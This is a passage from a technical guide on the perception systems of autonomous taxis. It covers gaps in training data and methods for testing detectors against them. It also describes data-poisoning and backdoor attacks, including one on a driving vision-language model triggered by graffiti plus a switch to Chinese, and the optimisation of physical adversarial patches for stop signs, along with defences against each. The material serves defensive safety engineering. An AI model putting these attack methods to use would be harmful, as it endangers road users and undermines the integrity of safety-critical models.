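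That protection works only if the collision check is independent of the language model. If the check takes its list of pedestrians from the same model, or if the model can lower the detector's confidence in an object, one sign can defeat both. Burbano and colleagues did not test any of these arrangements. A team that adopts one should repeat their kind of attack on the complete system and record what the vehicle does, including how often it stops unnecessarily.

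## Collecting data for the conditions the vehicle will meet

Detectors learn from recorded drives that people have labelled. If those recordings contain no half-covered stop signs in fog, the vehicle may drive past one even when every sensor is working and nobody has attacked the system. Before training, the team has to work out which conditions its recordings must contain and how much worse the detectors perform in conditions the recordings lack.

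### How the road can differ from the recordings

| What changes | Example for the taxi | Can the team list it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Low sun behind a stop sign | Mostly, from the ODD |
| Place | A British "50" sign looks like a German one but means miles per hour | Mostly, after a survey of the new streets |
| Sensors or mounting | A new camera sits slightly lower than the old one | Planned changes yes, gradual drift no |
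| Unknown objects | A sofa lies in the lane | Only in broad groups |
| Familiar objects in rare combinations | A lorry carries a stop sign on its back | The parts yes, all the combinations no |

The ODD and the vehicle's design largely determine which weather, places and sensors the data should cover. But a camera and a LiDAR can still drift out of alignment between services. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) mentions a data collection project that had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day.

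Nobody can list everything that might fall off a lorry. Rare combinations consist of elements the team already knows, but the number of combinations grows too fast for the team to record them all.

### Testing with synthetic corruptions

The cheapest way to measure how a change in conditions affects a model is to simulate it in existing recordings. Dong and colleagues simulated 27 corruptions, including snow, fog, sensor noise and misalignment, each at five strengths. They applied these corruptions to the public datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to create the benchmarks KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Because the clean and foggy versions show the same street, any difference in a model's score comes from the fog.

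The table gives mean average precision (mAP) scores on nuScenes recordings. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses objects, reports false ones or puts them in the wrong place, so a score of 70 does not mean that the model finds 70% of objects.

| Model and sensors | Tested by | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, cameras | Dong and colleagues, 2023 | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 |
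| CenterPoint, LiDAR | Dong and colleagues, 2023 | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| BEVFusion, both | Dong and colleagues, 2023 | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| FCOS3D, cameras | Li and colleagues, 2025 | 29.8 | 2.1 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| RoboDistill, both | Song and colleagues, 2026 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.0 |

Li and colleagues chose each corruption's strength at random, while the other two groups averaged over all five strengths, so Li's row is only roughly comparable with theirs.

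The newest result comes from *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents RoboDistill. RoboDistill loses 2.5 points in fog, compared with about 14 for BEVFusion. It builds on SAM, a general image model trained on 11 million pictures, but Song and colleagues also trained SAM on driving images with the same types of corruption as the benchmark. The smaller loss may partly reflect that extra training.

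*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which introduced a similar test for camera detectors, tells users not to train on its corruptions, because the test is meant to show how a model performs in conditions it has not seen. In synthetic rain on KITTI-C, the extra training raised SAM's score from 56.8 to 86.8. This is good evidence that a team can prepare a model for a condition it has listed, but little evidence about how the model will perform in conditions missing from the list.

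RoboDistill also has weaknesses outside the weather tests. Its score fell to 47.3 when part of the LiDAR's field of view was missing. A camera-only version scored 53.3 on clean data, so adding the incomplete LiDAR data was worse than using cameras alone. The large version processes only three frames a second on a data-centre processor, while the taxi's camera delivers ten.

Errors in the vehicle's own measurements can do more damage than weather. A LiDAR scan takes time, so software corrects each point for the vehicle's movement during it. Small errors in this correction reduced BEVFusion's score from 68.5 to 27.6 in Dong and colleagues' tests. A team that derives its list of conditions only from weather reports and maps would not think of testing for these errors.

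These benchmarks also omit many of the conditions that cannot be listed. The 27 corruptions include stretching or rotating a car, which tests an unusual shape, but they don't include an unexpected object such as a sofa in the road, or a taxi's move to a new city.

### How well synthetic conditions predict real ones

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many models that assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel, all trained on the same ordinary city images. It scored each model on synthetic corruptions and on real recordings of night, fog, rain and snow, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship.

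| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation between models in one score that the other can explain. It is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. Scores on images overlaid with pictures of frost predicted performance in real fog better than scores on synthetic fog did. That may be partly chance, but it shows that a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it tests.

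Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average over 15 corruptions that researchers do not need to record such conditions in the field. For a vehicle, their figures for fog and night support the opposite conclusion. An operator whose ODD includes fog needs a model that works in fog, and a good average does not show that it does.

Even a high correlation concerns only the ranking of models. If two models score 60 and 50 in synthetic snow and 40 and 30 in real snow, the synthetic test ranks them correctly but overstates both scores by 20 points. The test is therefore useful for choosing between models, but it cannot provide the failure rate that a safety case needs.

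Dong and colleagues report that detectors' results in their synthetic weather were consistent with results in real bad weather. Their study does not contradict the other one, because they simulated the physical effect of rain, snow and fog on LiDAR and tested models that detect objects in 3D. A team can check its own synthetic data by recording a modest number of real foggy scenes and testing whether its candidate models rank in the same order on both.

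### Recorded weather, new cities and new sensors

Recordings made in real fog don't have to be checked for realism, but they are scarce. According to *WeatherGen* (2025), collecting and preparing a LiDAR dataset of about a thousand scans in bad weather takes years.

Dong and colleagues note that the bad-weather datasets also come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training datasets. If a model trained on German streets does badly on Canadian winter recordings, the cause might be the snow, the streets or the LiDAR.

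A team with its own vehicles can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. Suppose a detector scores 70 at home in clear weather, 62 in a new city in clear weather, and 50 in the new city in snow. The change of city then accounts for 8 points of the drop and the snow for the other 12. A team that compared only the first and last scores might attribute all 20 points to snow and collect the wrong data.

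For a new camera, the equivalent test is to mount it beside the old one and drive the same route once. Both cameras record the same scenes at the same moment, so traffic and light do not affect the comparison. Differences in streets and sensors can have a large effect. In Sato and colleagues' tests, one detector design was far easier to fool with a ghost car when trained on nuScenes instead of Waymo's data, and the two datasets differ in both respects.

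### From the ODD to a list of recordings

The British standards body BSI has published a worked example for a detector of traffic signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts from the safety requirement that the model must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. He then asks which features of the ODD could prevent this and divides each into levels:

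- rain and fog: none, low, medium or high
- glare: none, or one of three angles
- ambient light: normal, bright or dark
- obscured part of the sign: none, 10% or 50%
- damage to the sign: none, minor or severe

The data must contain every viable combination of these features. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, which makes 74,304 cases across the 43 types of sign in Hawkins's example dataset. That dataset has about 52,000 images, so even if every image showed a different case, more than 22,000 cases would have no image. Some combinations cannot occur, but recording the rest several times each would still be impractical.

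A smaller target is to cover every pair of levels, such as high fog with a half-obscured sign. Six features give 183 pairs, and one image covers 15 of them. A model may handle each pair and still fail when three conditions coincide, so the team can add the triples that worry it most. Hawkins does something similar in his test data, adding fog with an obscured sign in low light because experts consider that combination difficult.

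When Hawkins counts the images in the dataset by feature, he finds too few with heavy rain, which he could not have learned from the total of 52,000. But the count covers only the listed features. It also overstates variety if hundreds of rainy images come from one drive, and it does not detect tampering with the images or labels.

Hawkins is less convincing on place and sensors. The vehicle will drive in the UK, but the images come from German roads and a different camera. He accepts the camera because it has the same resolution and comparable performance, and he removes signs that do not apply in the UK. This adds no British signs, and German streets, parked cars and buildings still appear behind the signs in the images. A team in this position should at least record a test set on British roads with the vehicle's camera before accepting the argument.

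### Searching the fleet's recordings

Vehicles already on the road record far more data than people can label, so the team has to search for useful moments. It can look for times when camera and LiDAR detections differed, when the tracker lost an object for a few frames, or when a person had to intervene. It can also take one image of a half-covered sign and search for similar ones.

Suppose each of a fleet's 1,000 taxis drives 300 km a day, and a half-covered stop sign appears once every 100,000 km, so the fleet passes three a day. If the search finds 90% of them and raises a false alarm every 1,000 km, reviewers get fewer than three useful clips a day and about 300 useless ones. That is still much less work than watching 300,000 km of driving.

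However, the cases that matter most are the hardest for this search to find: those in which the camera and LiDAR both miss an object. If the taxi passes the object without incident, the sensors do not disagree and nobody intervenes, so the recording looks like one of an empty road. The team should therefore also have people label a random sample of recordings to estimate how much the search overlooks.

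### Adding simulated and generated scenes

When the fleet does not record enough examples, the team can make them. Physical simulations can add snow to LiDAR data by calculating which beams the flakes would block, or fog by calculating how the droplets would scatter and weaken the light. Generative models instead learn from real recordings how bad weather changes the data. *WeatherGen* reports that its generated snow resembles real recordings more closely than simulated snow does, based on a two-dimensional plot of the data.

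Simulated snow seems to work best when combined with real snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained a LiDAR detector on different mixtures of clear scans, simulated snow and real snow from Canada. Simulated snow improved detection in snow, especially when combined with the real scans. *WILD SAM* (2026) also combines simulated and real data, but uses a model rather than a person to label the objects in the real scans. It reports consistent improvements on real recordings of bad weather.

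General-purpose changes to the data help much less. Dong and colleagues found that several standard ways of altering images and point clouds during training hardly improved robustness to the corruptions they tested. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise made a network worse in fog. A team that adds artificial rain to its training data should therefore repeat its tests in every other condition of the ODD.

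The model can also learn something false from generated images. If a generator adds rain to a sign and changes a "30" into an "80", the original label is wrong. Hawkins uses generative AI to add rain and glare and checks a random sample of the results. Random checks can catch a common fault, but a sample of a hundred images would usually miss a fault that occurs in one image out of a thousand.

Simulation does little for unknown objects, because somebody has to think of the sofa before the program can put it in the road.

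### Keeping the test separate

The team needs test recordings that were not used in training. At ten images a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if the team sets aside a random fifth of the images for testing, the model will have been trained on near copies of many of them. Holding back whole drives, streets and dates is safer.

The same applies to artificial conditions. If one program generates the fog for both training and testing, a high score may show only that the model has learned that program's fog. RoboDistill's results have this problem.

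In Hawkins's procedure, people who did not develop the model create the final test set and include extra images at the limits of each condition. His chosen model maintains the required score of 0.90 (on a scale from 0 to 1) up to a haze level of 0.5. An operator would need to convert that level to metres of visibility before using it to decide when to stop the taxis. The strengths 1 to 5 in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C would also need converting to physical measurements.

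A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time the team uses it to choose between two models, the choice is biased towards the one that happens to suit those particular images. New recordings make the test independent again, but the team must label them.

### How much driving a rare case requires

Suppose the taxi has met *n* half-covered stop signs and recognised all of them. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The miss rate that would make this chance only 5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

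$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 encounters and no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the taxis meet such a sign once every 100,000 km, they have to drive 300 million km to collect 3,000 encounters, which would take the fleet of 1,000 taxis 1,000 days.

A single miss raises the number of encounters needed to about 4,740, or 474 million km of driving. The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent. Passing the same sign 3,000 times, or photographing it in 3,000 frames, provides little evidence about other signs. If the team retrains the model after a year, it cannot simply assume the old record applies to the new model.

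Whether a 0.1% miss rate is good enough depends on the number of rare conditions. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 km and the perception system fails once in 1,000 encounters with it, that condition causes one miss per 100 million km. A hundred such conditions, each of which looks negligible alone, together cause one miss per million km.

A team can speed this up by staging encounters on a test track, where 100 a day gives 3,000 in a month. The limit of 0.1% then applies only to the signs, coverings and light on that track, and the team has to argue that they represent those on public roads. The team can stage only conditions that someone has listed, so it still needs ordinary driving to discover the others.

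### When someone supplies the missing condition

All these figures depend on how often the condition occurs naturally, but a person can make it occur more often. Suppose the training data contained few half-covered stop signs and the model misses 20% of them. If the fleet encounters three such signs a day naturally, it misses about four a week, scattered across the city. If an attacker chooses a junction that 300 of the fleet's taxis pass each day and hangs a jacket over half the stop sign, the fleet misses that sign 60 times a day.

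This attack needs no knowledge of neural networks. Li and colleagues note that researchers have even used shadows to deceive models. Each empty cell in the team's coverage table therefore also belongs in the TARA, with a feasibility rating based on how easily someone could create the condition. Covering a sign with a jacket is easier than creating heavy snow, so the team may want to fill the gap for covered signs first, even if snow is more common.

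More data can close gaps like this one, but it works much less well against a pattern that an attacker has optimised against the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, synthetic snow cut FCOS3D's score from 29.8 to 2.1, and an optimised change to the pixels cut it to 2.6. Snow stays the same after the team retrains the model, but an attacker can search for a new pattern that defeats the new model.

There are also too many possible patterns to record them all. A sticker made of 20 × 20 black or white squares has 2⁴⁰⁰ versions, about 10¹²⁰. A network does not need to see every version, because it learns to ignore most of them, but an attacker searches for the ones it does not ignore.

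In Li and colleagues' simulator tests, covering a car with a random texture lowered a detector's score for cars only from 99.8 to 98.2, while an optimised texture lowered it to 56.2. The detector already handled random textures almost perfectly, so adding more of them to the training data would have helped little.

By contrast, even a random patch on the car reduced the score to 24.3, and an optimised one reduced it to 16.5. Much of that weakness may be an ordinary gap in the training data, which pictures of cars with posters and stickers could narrow. Adding such pictures is worth trying first because it is cheap and also helps with harmless stickers.

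More recordings are unlikely to remove the remaining weakness. Kindermans and Staats found adversarial errors on almost all kinds of images even with nearly unlimited training data. To reduce these errors, the team has to use adversarial training, in which it runs the attacker's search itself while training the model.

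## Protecting training data and borrowed models from tampering

Before training a detector, a team needs to know whether it can trust the recordings, labels and networks it starts from. An attacker who tampers with the data (data poisoning) or with a borrowed network can make the taxi misread stop signs without access to the vehicle.

### Who could change what

A perception model usually has several sources. The team might start with a network that another organisation trained, then train it further on a public driving dataset and the team's own recordings. Contractors label some of the recordings by hand, and another model labels the rest. Once the taxis are in service, the team retrains the model on what they record.

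| Source | Who could tamper with it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recordings | Anyone on a street where the vehicles record; staff with access to storage | Objects in the scene; stored files |
| Contractors' labels | A labeller, or an intruder in the contractor's systems | Boxes, classes and lane lines |
| Public datasets | Whoever publishes, hosts or copies them | Images, scans and labels |
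| Pretrained networks | Whoever trained the network or hosts the download | The network's behaviour, with no trace in the team's own data |
| Automatic labels | Whoever tampered with the labelling model | Labels on every image that model processes |
| Retraining on fleet data | Someone who controls a vehicle or stages scenes for it | New recordings, or model updates computed in the vehicle |

The last row includes federated learning. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes it as exchanging models instead of sensitive data. This protects privacy, but the team cannot inspect the images behind an update.

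A dishonest labeller may not need to edit any images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes methods for finding everyday objects that already recur in large image collections. The labeller could then choose one such object and mislabel only the images that contain it.

Borrowed networks are risky because users may not check what they download. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on tampered networks, examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, with 39 models. Twenty-two model pages listed no fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file is altered. One well-known network had a fingerprint that did not match the download, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers suspected that someone had forgotten to update the fingerprint, but users would have overlooked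 real tampering just as easily. These findings are nine years old, so they are weak evidence about today's repositories.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a wrong answer

General poisoning makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. *BadNets* cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time. A team would probably notice, because the model would also fail on that class in the team's own tests.

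A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, if the training data contain 1,000 images of stop signs, an attacker could add a yellow square to 100 of them and change those labels to "speed limit". A model that ignores the square cannot tell the two groups apart, so it does best by answering "stop" every time, which still gives 100 errors against the altered labels. Training reduces errors, so it favours a model that uses the square to match all 1,000 labels.

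In the notation used earlier for training error, if *ρ* is the share of altered images, *T*(*x*) is an image with the trigger added and *y*\* is the attacker's label, training minimises

$$R = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x),y)] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(T(x)),y^{*})]$$

A clean test set contains no triggers, so a backdoored model can score as well on it as an untampered one. In the traffic-sign networks that *BadNets* examined, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was in the image, while the other neurons behaved as usual.

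Test images taken from the tampered collection are no better than clean ones at revealing a backdoor. They may include a stop sign with a yellow square, mislabeled "speed limit", in which case the test counts the backdoored model's wrong answer as correct. The team needs test labels from a source the attacker could not reach.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes no labels but adds a trigger to cars that are correctly labelled "car", so that the model learns to treat the trigger as evidence of a car. If a pedestrian later carries the trigger, this evidence can outweigh the pedestrian's shape. Because cars are easy to recognise without the trigger, training does little to make the model rely on it. The attacker therefore has to design a trigger that a substitute model already strongly associates with cars.

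*BadDreamer* (2026) uses a similar trick on world models, which predict the next few frames of a driving video. The attacker adds a rider to the first four frames of a clip and leaves the next four, which the model learns to predict, as the camera recorded them. The model learns that this rider disappears, and a planner that relies on the prediction may treat the road as clear.

### What the driving experiments measured

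The table gives the main results. "Clean accuracy" compares an honest model with a tampered one on data without triggers.

| Experiment | Share of data altered | Trigger | Success | Clean accuracy | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, stop signs | 10% was enough in a separate test on digits | Small square, bomb or flower on the sign | 90–94% | 90% → 87–90% | Digital, plus one photographed sign |
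| Liao and colleagues, lanes in city traffic | 10% | Patch of mud | 76% | 75% → 74% | Digital |
| Liao and colleagues, shifted lanes | 10% | Traffic cone | 57% | Not measured on these roads | 100 photographs from closed roads |
| Parsons and Li, LiDAR | 0.5% | Cluster of points | 73% | Close to the honest model | Digital |
| Wang and colleagues, vision-language model | 2.5%, 5%, 10% | Graffiti plus a change of language | 75%, 95%, 100% | Some scores up, some down | Digital |

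The success rates are not directly comparable, because a shifted lane, a misclassified pedestrian and an altered text answer are different outcomes.

The sign experiment in *BadNets* shows that average accuracy can hide damage to one class. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy over all signs fell by only 3 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%. Checking each class separately would have given a team reason to investigate. With the flower as trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by less than 4 points, which is easier to miss. In a physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

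In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add mud or traffic cones to road scenes. They tested attacks on four lane detectors that made lanes disappear, shift sideways or rotate. In city traffic, the average success rate ranged from 67% to 76%, depending on the detector. The mud-triggered shift succeeded 74% of the time on one detector, which therefore followed the attacker's lanes about as accurately as it normally follows real ones.

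For their physical test, Liao and colleagues photographed real cones by day and night on four closed roads. Success fell to 57%, and simulated rain, blur or partial covering reduced it to 45–49%. No vehicle steered on these outputs, so the test does not show whether a car would leave its lane.

LiDAR triggers designed in simulation must also work on the street, where surfaces reflect laser light differently. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) simulated the LiDAR signal from a strongly reflective coating and added it to the training data. They report a 93.5% attack success rate on LiDAR and camera recordings they collected outdoors. The tampered detectors either drew too small a box around a vehicle or missed it.

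In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) altered far less data and left every label correct, yet their detector mistook pedestrians and cyclists for cars. However, they added the trigger's points to recorded scans, at the centre of each victim's bounding box. A real laser usually stops at the surface of a body, so a physical object might not produce the same pattern. Parsons and Li call the physical attack plausible but leave the question open.

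Combining sensors does not remove the threat. *BadFusion* (2024) found that earlier camera triggers did little against camera-LiDAR fusion, because sparse LiDAR points preserved only scattered, inconsistent parts of the trigger. A trigger designed for the fusion step succeeded much more often, even though the attacker changed only the camera images.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, attacked DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Their trigger combines graffiti on a wall with a question in Chinese instead of English. In the larger of two versions, graffiti alone worked only 12% of the time on average, while changing the language alone worked 95% of the time. An attacker who painted graffiti would therefore achieve little unless they could also change the language of the question. The success rates for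 individual settings are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test cases, so the difference between 95% and 100% may be a single case.

Wang and colleagues also report that the backdoor improved the model's performance on clean questions, which they attribute to a regularising effect of the trigger. The evidence is mixed, since one measure of word overlap with the reference answers rose from 57 to between 59 and 67, but two other measures fell slightly. Some rival attacks they tested also raised the word-overlap score, so the improvement may have little to do with their trigger. Even so, a team cannot rely on a drop in performance to detect tampering.

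A trigger can also be an event. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the paths of several other vehicles as the trigger to attack driving agents that learn from recorded data. No single image contains that trigger, so reviewing images one at a time would not reveal it.

### How easy is it to reach the data?

Pavlitska and colleagues rate training-data poisoning as highly feasible in their TARA, citing "easy injection". In their scenario, an attacker uploads manipulated images to a dataset. This fits a public collection that accepts contributions. Chaturvedi and colleagues likewise assume that the victim trains on a tampered public dataset.

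Parsons and Li, however, argue that companies that record and label their own data keep tight control of the labels, so an outsider can alter only the scenes that the vehicles record. They therefore designed an attack that leaves the labels unchanged.

Altering enough scenes could still be hard. Suppose each of the fleet's 1,000 taxis records ten images a second for ten hours a day. In 100 days they record 36 billion images, and the team selects 200,000 for training. To match Parsons and Li's 0.5%, the attacker needs the trigger in 1,000 of the selected images. If the team selects at random, the trigger has to appear in 180 million recorded images, or 5,000 hours of recording. That would take fifty marked cars, each in view of a taxi for an hour a day.

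However, teams search for unusual moments rather than selecting at random, and their search might pick out a strange object on a car roof. The attacker could then use far fewer cars. An employee or intruder who can write to the dataset would need no cars and could replace 1,000 files in minutes.

A single feasibility rating therefore hides large differences between sources. For a team with a closed pipeline, a "high" rating seems too pessimistic for staged scenes but reasonable for a network downloaded without checks, so the team should rate each source separately.

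Industry practice provides less evidence than laboratory experiments. Liao and a co-author list affiliations with the Chinese carmaker Changan, so at least one manufacturer has a link to research on the threat. But the researchers in these experiments planted the backdoors in their own models. Their results show what a tampered dataset can do but don't confirm that tampering has happened at a carmaker.

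### Recording, signing and restricting access

The first defence is a provenance record for every image, showing which vehicle recorded it and when, who or what labelled it, and which training runs used it. The team can use these records to detect files that no fleet vehicle produced and to find every image that a particular contractor or model labelled. The records cannot reveal a staged scene, because a fleet vehicle records it in the normal way.

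Fingerprints show whether a file has changed since the team computed them, but they offer little protection if the attacker can change them too. *BadNets* notes that someone who edits a download page can list a tampered model with a matching fingerprint. The paper therefore recommends digital signatures. The publisher signs the file with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but an intruder without the key cannot produce a valid one.

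A signature proves who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not prove that the contents are correct. If a contractor signs labels that one of its staff has already falsified, the signature check will still pass. The "monitoring of data integrity" that Pavlitska and colleagues propose has the same limit if it detects only later changes.

Access control limits how much one person can alter. If 100 labellers share the work equally, each handles 1% of the images, so one dishonest labeller could alter 0.5% of them but not the 10% in Liao and colleagues' experiments. The team can also require a second person to approve changes to finished labels. It should assign images at random so that labellers cannot choose images containing a particular object. These measures do not stop an intruder who takes over an administrator's account, so the team should keep the change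 log where that account cannot edit it.

### Checking labels and images

In duplicate labelling, a second person labels a sample of images without seeing the first set of labels. If a share *ρ* of labels is false and the team checks *n* random images, the chance of encountering at least one false label is

$$1-(1-\rho)^n$$

If an attacker has falsified 10% of the labels, rechecking 44 randomly chosen images gives a 99% chance of finding at least one false label. If the attacker has falsified only 0.5%, the team needs to recheck about 920. But honest labellers also make mistakes. If they mislabel 2% of images, most of the errors found in the second case will be innocent, so the team has to check whether some of the mislabelled images have something in common, such as a cone in the same place.

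Duplicate labelling should work well against the lane attack. Liao and colleagues taught the detector to shift lanes using false labels offset by 60 pixels, three times the error that their accuracy measure tolerates. A second labeller who marked the lanes correctly would contradict those labels. Liao and colleagues did not include this check among the defences they tested. Duplicate labelling would not expose Parsons and Li's attack, because both labellers would correctly write "car".

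Simple counts of languages and repeated phrases can also reveal tampering that sophisticated tools miss. The trigger that Wang and colleagues describe as stealthy puts Chinese questions into a mainly English dataset, and their poisoned answers all begin with the same phrase. These counts would probably reveal both. An attacker who knew about them could choose less conspicuous wording.

Liao and colleagues tried three automatic detectors of manipulated images, and each caught less than 3% of their tampered city scenes. The detectors judged over 90% of untouched images correctly, but this still allows false alarms on up to 10% of them. Most flagged images might therefore be untouched. One of the detectors caught 59% of the images from an earlier lane attack that used cruder mud, so inspection makes careless attacks riskier for the attacker.

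A 2025 vision-language model used to detect anomalies flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. Newer models may detect more, but a cone beside a road is not an anomaly in itself. The sign of an attack is that the cone and the false lane labels occur together, so an inspection tool needs to check the labels as well as the image.

### Scanning the trained model

If the checks on the data find nothing, the team can examine the model. One common approach searches, for each class, for a small pattern that makes the model assign many images to that class incorrectly. If one class requires a much smaller pattern than the others, someone may have planted a backdoor. The result is only a warning, because untampered networks are also vulnerable to adversarial patches, and the scan can flag that weakness as a backdoor.

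The scan also has to cover the right kind of trigger. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel, describes a printed trigger that works only on a particular object, such as the rear of a red car. A scan that pastes patterns onto random images would rarely put the right pattern on the right object. It would also miss a trigger made of other vehicles' movements, or one that needs both a picture and a sentence.

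According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, triggers that are harder to see are often easier to destroy by changing the image. Cropping, blurring and recolouring the training images may therefore weaken a faint pattern, but they are less likely to remove a solid object such as a cone. A cone still worked as a trigger in nearly half of Liao and colleagues' blurred photographs.

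*BadNets* suggests inspecting parts of the network that are never active during validation. Pruning removes neurons altogether. Liao and colleagues removed 50 of the 512 neurons in a lane detector's last convolutional layer, and the attack's success rate barely changed. Removing 400 cut the success rate from 74% to 16%, but also cut accuracy on clean images from 74% to 21%. The backdoor in that detector apparently shared neurons with ordinary lane detection.

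### Retraining from a trusted state

Further training on clean data takes little effort, but it can leave an attack mostly effective. When Liao and colleagues ran 50 passes over clean data, the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Clean images never show the trigger with its correct label, so training on them does little to weaken the link the model has learned between the trigger and the wrong label.

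A backdoor can also survive when a borrowed network is adapted to a new task. *BadNets* retrained the final layers of a tampered network for American traffic signs on clean Swedish ones. The resulting network's accuracy on clean signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of one adapted from an untampered network. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the untampered one. By amplifying the trigger neurons before release, the attacker could lower accuracy on those signs to 45.1%, but this also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%. A user with no untampered network for comparison might have accepted 68.3% as normal.

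A safer repair is to return to a model and dataset from before the tampering, remove the suspect data and retrain. This requires the provenance records. If the team discovers in October that a contractor falsified labels in March, it has to discard every model trained on those labels and every automatic label those models produced. Without these records, the team may have to start again from raw recordings.

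If the investigation has revealed the trigger, the team can add it to clean test images and confirm that the new model ignores it. Otherwise, the team has to rely on the history of its data, because the old model also scored well on clean images despite its backdoor.

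## Training a model to resist altered signs and objects

Clean data and a trustworthy starting network do not protect the taxi from a sticker that someone later puts on a stop sign. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern, confined to one area of the scene, that causes a model to make mistakes. To design it, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, as engineers do in training, but adjusts the pattern instead of the network.

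### How an attacker finds a patch

The attacker first chooses a wrong output for the model to give, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign or no detection at all for a pedestrian. A program then places a trial pattern on images of the object, computes how each pixel of the pattern affects the model's output, and changes the pattern slightly to bring the output closer to the chosen one. It repeats these steps many times.

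A pattern designed on a single photograph would probably fail on the street, because the distance and angle change from one image to the next. The program therefore averages a pattern's success over many distances, angles and lighting conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose pattern A causes an error in every image taken at 10 metres but in none taken at nine other distances, while pattern B causes an error in 70% of images at all ten. A's average is only 10%, so the program selects B.

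Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put these requirements into one formula:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert_p + N(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim V}\,\big[L(f(x+T_x(M\delta)),\,y^{*})\big]$$

The mask *M* confines the pattern *δ* to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps it inconspicuous. *V* is the collection of images under varying conditions, *T*ₓ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in image *x*, and *y*\* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. *N* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, *N* multiplies that colour's distances to all printable colours, so the penalty is zero if the colour matches any of them.

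### The stop-sign experiment

Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers, one trained on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. In the stationary test, they photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier produced the attacker's chosen label and had classified an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. In the drive-by test, they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 32 km/h, starting about 76 metres away, and classified every tenth frame.

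| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 67% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 85% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 88% |

The graffiti failed to fool the model in five positions, four of them only 1.5 metres from the sign. A taxi that close should already have stopped, so the 67% success rate understates the danger.

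The researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it in the same way as in the images used to design the pattern. With partly random cropping, the black and white stickers produced the chosen answer in 70% of cases on one network and some wrong answer in 90%. On the other network, the figures were 60% and 100%. The attack also required white-box access, and no detector had to find the sign first.

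Later attacks target detectors directly. Yan and Hu (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, design a patch that lowers the detector's confidence, shifts its bounding boxes and disrupts the step that removes duplicate boxes. A detector that withstands the patch at one stage may still fail at another.

Distance still limits what a patch can do. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres. It made the detector fail in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames closer than that. Wu and colleagues explain that the camera could not capture enough of the pattern from far away, and that the patch was less effective up close because the attacker's optimisation had included few close-ups.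 The test used a research detector, so it does not show whether cars on sale fail in the same way.

### Putting the attacker's search inside training

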